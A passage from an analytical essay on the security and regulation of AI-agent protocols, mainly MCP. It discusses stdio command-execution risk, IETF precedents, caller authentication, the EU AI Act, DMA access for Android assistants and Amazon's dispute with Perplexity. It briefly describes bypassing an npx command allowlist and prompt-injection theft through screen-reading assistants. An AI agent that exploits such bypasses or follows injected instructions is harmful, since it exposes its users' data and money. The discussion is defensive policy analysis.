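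Changing the official kits would have reached only those who installed the new version, although OX wrote that one change would instantly protect everyone who builds on them. For those who did install it, existing servers would have stopped working until their authors published manifests. A manifest also shows only how to start a server, not whether its code is malicious, so the developer of the altered Postmark server could have published a valid one.

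OX also suggested a list of permitted commands. This would break fewer servers but offer less protection, because the list would probably include `npx`, which can run almost any package. In one of OX's cases, a tool called Upsonic had such a list, and an attacker could bypass it by giving `npx` different arguments. A third option was to require an explicit setting wherever the command can change while the application is running. This seems the best compromise of the three, because it would leave fixed configurations alone and make the risky ones easy for auditors to find.

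The written rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) rely mainly on user consent. Its *Security Best Practices* requires clients with one-click installation to show the full command, warn that it can be dangerous and wait for approval, but only recommends running the server in a sandbox. Cantina's *MCP stdio code execution risk* quotes the maintainers' meeting notes from March 2026: "STDIO = arbitrary local binary execution." A consent screen can help someone who is installing a server, but it does not protect a web service where a stranger's input reaches the configuration and nobody sees the screen.

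Anthropic is right that no protocol can make it safe to run a stranger's program with full permissions, but OX is also right that building a safeguard into the official kits would take less work overall than adding it to thousands of applications separately. Adding it to the kits would have been easier in 2024, when there were few existing servers for the change to break.

### What the IETF declined to build

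Features that many people depend on are hard to remove, so what a standards body leaves out also matters. In 1999, engineers in an IETF group working on internet telephony asked whether their design should support wiretapping, as some telephone standards did. Nearly 500 people joined a mailing list to discuss it, and 29 spoke at a general meeting. Few spoke strongly in favour, but many in the room abstained.

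In May 2000, the IETF (2000) declined to consider wiretapping requirements in its standards, for two main reasons. First, laws differ between countries, while the same protocols run in all of them. Second, a function that secretly copies messages to a third party makes a system more complex and creates an access point that the operator has to protect, so the system is less secure even when nobody is using the wiretap. The IETF took no position on whether wiretapping is morally wrong.

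The opposing argument was that someone would build the function anyway. *The IETF's position on technology to support legal intercept*, the message that opened the discussion, raised the question of whether the IETF should do the work itself to make it as secure as possible and auditable. The prediction came partly true. The IETF's refusal kept wiretapping out of the common standard but not out of network equipment. Cisco, which makes such equipment, published its own design for lawful interception. *New Rules On Internet Wiretapping Challenged* (Baker, 2005) dates the design to October 2004 and names its three authors, including Baker, who had chaired the IETF when it refused.

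The IETF's 2000 policy defined wiretapping as targeting a particular person's communications, so random monitoring of a large population did not count. That gap became important in 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, revealed how widely intelligence agencies were monitoring the internet. *IETF Issues RFC 7258 Declaring That Pervasive Monitoring Is An Attack* (Robachevsky, 2014) links the IETF's next statement to these revelations.

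*Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack* (Farrell and Tschofenig, 2014) records the IETF's consensus that protocol designers should, where they can, make mass monitoring infeasible or much more expensive. The motive for monitoring does not matter, because police and criminals can use the same technique and a protocol cannot block it for only one of them. Designers have to consider the problem early, because changing the architecture late is "very costly", and they must be able to explain how they considered it. The statement allows useful monitoring, such as spam filtering, and acknowledges that the IETF does not control how people use its standards.

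#### The Salt Typhoon intrusions

A 1994 law requires American telephone companies to be able to intercept calls when a court orders it. In late 2024, US officials disclosed that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group they linked to the Chinese government, had broken into several of these companies. China denied involvement. The FBI and CISA said the hackers had stolen customers' call records and intercepted the communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. The agencies said the hackers had also copied information about court-ordered surveillance requests. A foreign government could use such information to learn which of its agents the FBI was watching.

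The intrusions illustrate the IETF's warning about protecting access to a wiretap, but they do not show that the 1994 law was to blame. The hackers also exploited ordinary weaknesses in network equipment, and call records would have attracted them even without interception systems.

A similar requirement for AI agents could be more dangerous, because one assistant may have access to its owner's mail, bank account and medical records. A rule that gave officials secret, live access to every assistant would create the kind of entry point the IETF refused to design. That objection does not rule out an audit log that the user knows about, because the IETF's definition of a wiretap covers only delivery to a third party without the knowledge of either side.

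### Where the comparison with the internet breaks down

MCP is two years old, and its developers update it far more often than engineers changed the internet's basic protocols. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) describes the July revision as the fifth release. The official software development kits for four programming languages supported it the day it was released. By contrast, much of the internet still uses IPv4, which dates from 1981.

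Fast releases help only if someone installs them. Many popular MCP servers no longer have active maintainers, according to project documentation cited by the NSA. OX Security marked only three of the ten vulnerabilities in its published list as patched.

Control over the programs people use is also more concentrated, because a few large companies make the most popular assistants. A company that controls both ends of a connection can add a protection quickly. WhatsApp, for example, finished switching on end-to-end encryption for about a billion users in April 2016. An assistant's maker does not control other companies' servers, but it can warn users about servers that lack a protection or refuse to connect to them, as browser makers eventually did with unencrypted sites.

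Browser makers had that power throughout the years when most of the web was unencrypted. Using it became much more reasonable once free certificates let even small sites comply. Concentration therefore makes a quick change possible but doesn't guarantee one, and it has little effect on companies that build their own agents with the open-source kits.

Bucknall and colleagues suggest MCP equivalents for each of the three changes that spread HTTPS. Free tools could scan and certify servers, the official kits could warn about uncertified ones, and governments or large companies could require certification for critical servers. Stanley argues in *MCP security isn't inevitable* that registries, lists of approved servers and checks by platforms are already starting to reduce the risk. But a web certificate only has to confirm who controls a domain, which software can check in seconds, while no comparable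 test can establish that an MCP server will behave honestly.

The greatest difference between HTTPS and MCP is that HTTPS technology worked long before most sites adopted it, while there is still no reliable defence against prompt injection for MCP to adopt. The problem is therefore partly technical as well as economic. People's susceptibility to scams changes slowly, but companies replace their models every few months, and a new model may be easier or harder to deceive. When a company improves a model that runs in its own data centre, the improvement can reach all the model's users without any server owner having to act.

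Bucknall and colleagues advise assuming that agent protocols could face difficulties at least as great as the internet's. That seems too pessimistic for protections that a few assistant makers can switch on by themselves, and the paper does not establish that MCP already has a security deficit. The internet is a better guide for protections that require thousands of independent server owners to change their systems, such as payment permissions with a spending limit or audit records that different companies can combine.

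## Laws that require control and laws that require connection

Server owners who gain little from a protection may still add it if a law penalises them for leaving it out. But some laws on connected software require controls, and others require companies to open their systems to rivals. The European Union's AI Act will require some AI systems to keep logs and let people intervene, while its Digital Markets Act (DMA) requires Google to give rival assistants deeper access to Android phones. In the United States, Amazon and the AI company Perplexity are in court over whether a website may decide which agents to admit.

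### How a voluntary specification becomes binding

Publishing a technical standard does not oblige anyone to follow it. Someone else has to impose consequences for ignoring it, usually in one of four ways.

| Route | Example | Cost of ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| A law or regulator cites it | US phone companies must authenticate callers' numbers | Fines, or other companies refusing their calls |
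| Buyers demand it | Card companies require shops to follow their security standard | Losing the ability to take cards |
| A court treats it as reasonable care | A tug owner had not fitted radios | Damages after an accident |
| A dominant platform refuses everything else | Since 2024, Gmail has required senders of more than 5,000 messages a day to authenticate them | Gmail delays or rejects the messages |

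Courts can hold a company to a precaution that no law mentions. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm after their masters missed weather warnings because the tugs had no working radios. The owner argued that few tugs carried radios, but a US appeals court held it liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution. A customer whose agent made a payment without asking could similarly argue that the company should have followed MCP's recommendation that a person be able to refuse any tool call. The company could reply that it had good reasons for a different design, and the court would rule only after the payment had been made.

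A law also needs a precise text to cite. *Closing the Gaps in AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) found that AI standards lacked adequate rules on delegation, consent and authentication, the rules a law on agents would need most.

### Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control

Two browser signals show how much legal force matters. Each is a single line that the browser adds to its requests for web pages:

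```
DNT: 1
Sec-GPC: 1
```

The first is Do Not Track, which Firefox began offering in 2011. The setting sent websites a signal that the user did not want to be tracked, but websites and advertisers never agreed on what counted as tracking. When Microsoft switched the signal on by default in 2012, advertisers objected that it no longer expressed a user's choice. A California law required websites to disclose how they responded to the signal, but a site could comply by stating that it ignored the signal. Most sites ignored it. The W3C group working on the standard closed in 2019 without finishing it, and Firefox removed the setting in 2025.

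The second signal, Global Privacy Control, dates from 2020. California residents already had a legal right to tell a business to stop selling their personal data, and the state's regulations require businesses to treat the signal as such a request. In 2022 the cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle accusations by the state's attorney general, including that it had ignored the signal. From January 2027, California will also require browser makers to offer a setting that sends an opt-out signal.

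The signals are almost identical technically, but California law defines what a business must stop doing when it receives the newer one. Investigators can check compliance by visiting a site with the signal on and watching which advertising companies still receive data. The rule exempts most small businesses, and a site may still use the data it collects for its own purposes.

An agent protocol could easily add a similar field, such as a request that a server not pass a user's data to other companies. Without a law requiring servers to honor it, the field would probably be no more effective than Do Not Track. Even with such a law, violations would be harder to detect, because a server can pass data on without involving the user's browser or assistant.

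### Authenticating telephone calls

A standard required by law may still not solve the problem it was meant to address. Telephone fraudsters often display a false caller ID number, such as a bank's. Congress passed a law against this in 2019, and since June 2021 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has required large US phone companies to use the STIR/SHAKEN standards. Smaller companies had later deadlines.

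The caller's phone company attaches a digital signature to the call, with one of three grades. An A means that the company knows the customer and has established that the customer may use the number. A B means that it knows the customer but has not established this. A C means only that the call entered its network from somewhere else. The recipient's phone company checks the signature and may display a mark such as "caller verified".

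Calls lose their signatures when they pass through older, non-internet parts of the phone network. TransNexus, a company that sells call-authentication software, found in 2024 that well under half of the calls passing between phone companies still had a signature on arrival. Fraudsters can also rent real numbers and get valid signatures for them.

In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a call in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary election. Caller ID showed the number of a local Democratic organiser who had nothing to do with the calls. Lingo Telecom had nevertheless signed the calls with an A, and it later paid $1 million to settle with the FCC. The signature made the fraudulent calls look more trustworthy, but it also identified a company that the regulator could hold responsible.

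Complaints to the Federal Trade Commission about unwanted calls fell from about 5 million in 2021 to 2 million in 2024. However, the call-blocking company YouMail estimates that Americans received slightly more than 50 billion automated calls in each of those years, including legitimate ones such as appointment reminders. Regulators were also suing offenders and cutting off phone companies that carried illegal calls, so it is hard to say how much authentication reduced complaints. Like call authentication, a signed identity for an agent could show who vouches for the agent, but not whether its request is honest.

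### Logs and human oversight under the EU AI Act

The AI Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify dangerous situations and monitor how the system works, and companies must keep them for at least six months. The Act lists specific contents for the records only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those records must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified it.

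Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that a person can understand their limits, notice faults, disregard the output and stop the system. It does not generally require a person to approve each action. If an agent ranks job applicants, for example, it could be enough for a recruiter with the time and authority to change the ranking to review it. The organisation using the system must assign this oversight to someone competent. A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

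The Act leaves the technical details to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, which means regulators assume its system meets the requirements the standard covers unless they have evidence otherwise. Following the standard is voluntary, but a company that uses another method must prove that its method meets the requirements.

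These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect six days earlier postponed them, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports. Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027, and systems embedded in regulated products until 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* (2026). The European standard on logging is due in May 2027. If it arrives on time and the Commission cites it at once, companies with stand-alone systems will have about seven months to apply it.

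#### Which agents count as high-risk

Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose. National Law Review (2026) names employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the fields the Act lists. An agent is not high-risk just because it uses tools, or even because it can move money.

| What the agent does | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
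| Ranks job applicants | Yes | The Act lists recruitment, and ranking people involves profiling them |
| Assesses whether a person can get a loan | Yes | The Act lists credit assessment |
| Looks for card fraud | No | The Act exempts fraud detection from the credit category |
| Finds a free hour for a job interview | Probably not | A narrow procedural task, provided the agent does not profile the applicant |
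| Pays a plumber's invoice | No | The Act does not list household payments |

Products such as lifts and medical devices enter the category by a separate route, mainly when AI is part of the product's safety system. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the Commission has published draft guidelines on the category's boundaries.

General-purpose agents are harder to classify because their users choose the tasks. An employer that uses an assistant sold for ordinary office work to rank job applicants can acquire the legal duties of a developer of a high-risk system. It may have to produce logs from an assistant and several MCP servers that it did not build. Article 12's record-keeping duty applies to the AI system, not to the protocol, so a volunteer who publishes a calendar server does not have to keep records under it.

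The double payment to the plumber in the earlier example therefore falls outside both duties, even though it cost the user 480 euros.

### Opening Android to rival assistants

The Digital Markets Act requires connection. It applies to "gatekeepers", very large platforms that other businesses depend on to reach customers. Article 6(7) requires them to give competitors free and effective access to the operating system features that their own services use. On 16 July 2026 the Commission decided how this requirement applies to AI assistants on Android, which about 60% of mobile users in Europe use.

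The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* (2026) lists eleven features that Google has to open. A rival assistant will be able to respond to its own spoken wake word, use the microphone, camera and screen, run in the background and act in other apps. Google has to provide most of this by August 2027. It has another year to let several assistants listen for different wake words at the same time.

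Two of the features let an assistant act in other apps, but they give the apps' developers different amounts of control. With structured integration, a developer chooses which functions to offer, such as "send a message", much as an MCP server offers tools. With screen automation, the assistant opens the app in a hidden window and operates it as a person would. The Commission's description of screen automation mentions the user's consent but not the developer's.

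The user has to consent to each assistant's access. For five sensitive features, including both ways of acting in apps, Google may also require assistants to be certified for privacy and security. Google has to accept applications from 1 May 2027 and decide on each within four weeks. Independent certifiers will also be able to assess assistants.

#### Openness against security

The Commission argues that Google has reserved the most useful features for its own assistant, Gemini, so rivals cannot compete however good their models are. It also argues that user consent, certification and existing privacy law provide enough protection. *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (2026), a working paper from the think tank Bruegel, called the draft measures "a substantive and well-targeted intervention".

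Google's Android security leads, Kleidermacher and Liderman (2026), disagree, arguing in *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI* that the final measures undermine Android's security. According to MLex's *Google warns of privacy threats in EU's move* (2026), Google expects more fraud, malware and privacy breaches, and wants control of the vetting for itself and phone makers.

Apple has gone further and withheld its new Siri AI from the EU. Apple (2026) said in June that it could not offer the product there because regulators would make it give any AI system nearly unlimited access to a user's device. It had proposed an intermediary program, the Trusted System Agent, through which rival assistants could use the same features as Siri. The Next Web's *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* reports that Apple also wanted to launch Siri AI first and introduce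 the intermediary over 18 months, which would have given Siri a head start, and that the Commission rejected both proposals. According to Geo News (2026), a Commission spokesman replied that nothing in the DMA stops Apple from launching new products, and that Apple had sought an exemption.

Others think the Commission gave Google too much control. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) points out that the five restricted features are almost exactly the ones a competitor needs most. The certification criteria include being "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", which is harder to test than a technical connection. Google can also suspend a certified assistant if it has consistent evidence of serious harm to users. In an earlier decision about Apple, the Commission wrote that a gatekeeper could not choose who benefits from interoperability. *Keeping the Gate* suggests that the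 Commission now sees agents as riskier than the headphones and watches in that case.

The danger is real, even though Google and Apple profit from keeping rivals out. An assistant that reads the screen, sees private messages and can send data out gives an attacker everything needed for theft by prompt injection. Shaikh and Montaruli found large differences between models, which supports testing assistants rather than trusting one because its maker also supplies the phone's operating system. A certifier could set a maximum success rate for a changing set of attacks and apply it to Gemini as well. This would give the Commission a measurable standard and make it harder for Google to exclude a rival on vague grounds.

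### Access to search records and bank accounts

Other European rules require companies to open their data. On the day of the Android decision, the Commission also specified how Google must share anonymised search data with competitors, including AI chatbots that offer search. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) gives January 2027 as the start date. Before sharing data, Google may assess whether a recipient poses serious security or data protection risks.

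Ko and colleagues' test on the AOL search histories showed that anonymising search records is difficult. Those histories kept each person's searches together, which gave their agent many clues to combine. The risk from Google's data will depend largely on whether recipients can tell that two searches came from the same person. The Commission has worked out several layers of anonymisation with privacy experts and can tighten them later.

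European payment law has combined access with control for longer. Banks must let licensed companies read a customer's account or start a payment if the customer agrees. Each company must identify itself to the bank with a certificate. The bank may refuse access only for objective, documented reasons related to unauthorised or fraudulent access, and must report the refusal to its regulator.

For most online payments, the customer must also give an approval that is valid only for a specific amount and payee. An MCP scope such as `payments:write` specifies neither. With a European bank, the user in the plumber example would normally have to approve 480 euros and then 495 euros to the same person, giving them two chances to notice the mistake. Banks may skip this step for some payments, such as those to payees the customer has marked as trusted, so a plumber the user hires regularly might still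 be paid twice.

### Amazon against Perplexity

Online shops have no such duty. Amazon is a gatekeeper under the DMA, but Article 6(7) covers operating systems and virtual assistants, not marketplaces. Amazon has therefore tried to decide for itself which agents may shop on its site.

Perplexity's browser, Comet, contains an assistant that can shop on Amazon from the user's account. Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not allow this. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026), Perplexity declined to send an identifying label that Amazon could have used to recognise and block the assistant. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* (2025) reports that Amazon sued in November 2025, alleging that Comet disguised itself as Google's Chrome browser. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against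 hacking, and a similar California law.

In March 2026, a trial judge found "strong evidence" of a violation and ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that an appeals court suspended the order while it considered the case.

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, cancelled the order. Comet runs on the user's computer. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and gets instructions back, but only the user's browser contacts Amazon. According to Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, the ruling depended on the word "whoever" in the hacking law, which punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without permission. The court held that the assistant is a tool, so the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon.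 The judges also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary people criminals for using such an assistant.

Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). This latest ruling does not end the lawsuit. The judges also limited the ruling's reach, saying, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026).

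The result might differ for an assistant that runs in its maker's data centre and contacts a shop from there, as many MCP clients do. Ropes & Gray advise that an agent is less likely to break the hacking law if it contacts the website from the user's device. That may encourage companies to build agents that look like ordinary browsers and are harder for a website to recognise as agents.

#### Identification and user choice

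Amazon argues that a company that shops for customers should do so openly and accept a retailer's refusal. It compares agents to food delivery apps, which must respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. It also says that agents spoil the personalised shopping Amazon offers. In the original complaint, it described Perplexity's conduct as trespass that "involves code rather than a lockpick".

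Perplexity replied that large companies use legal threats to block innovation, and that customers should be free to choose an assistant. It compared Comet to a browser that fills in a delivery address. It also accused Amazon of protecting the revenue it earns from ads and upselling, since an agent that goes straight to the requested product may ignore both.

Amazon has since turned to contract law. The appeals court had noted that its ruling did not prevent Amazon from regulating access through its terms of service. Constantin (2026) reported on 21 September, in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, that Amazon had filed an amended complaint against Perplexity and blocked Muse, an assistant from Meta. Amazon says Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent cannot see passwords or payment methods.

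A website can win a contract claim even when a hacking claim fails. The data company hiQ won an appeals ruling on hacking law over its copying of public LinkedIn profiles, but a trial court later found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a permanent ban and 500,000 dollars in damages. hiQ had broken the agreement itself, but Amazon's contract claim over Comet might be against the shoppers who use it, and Amazon may not want to sue its own customers. In comments below McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman warns that if every website could bar agents by contract, people might break rules they had never read. He also sees why the law might respect a refusal as clear as Amazon's.

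Amazon has the better argument on identification, because a shop that cannot tell a customer's agent from a thief with a stolen password has a security problem and cannot trace an agent's mistakes. But a shop that knows which agent is calling can exclude it for competing as well as for being unsafe, so Perplexity has the better argument on choice. European payment law addresses these problems separately by requiring the company seeking access to an account to identify itself and limiting the bank's reasons for refusing. American law gives Comet's users no comparable right to access Amazon's store through the assistant, so if Perplexity labelled it, Amazon could block it immediately.
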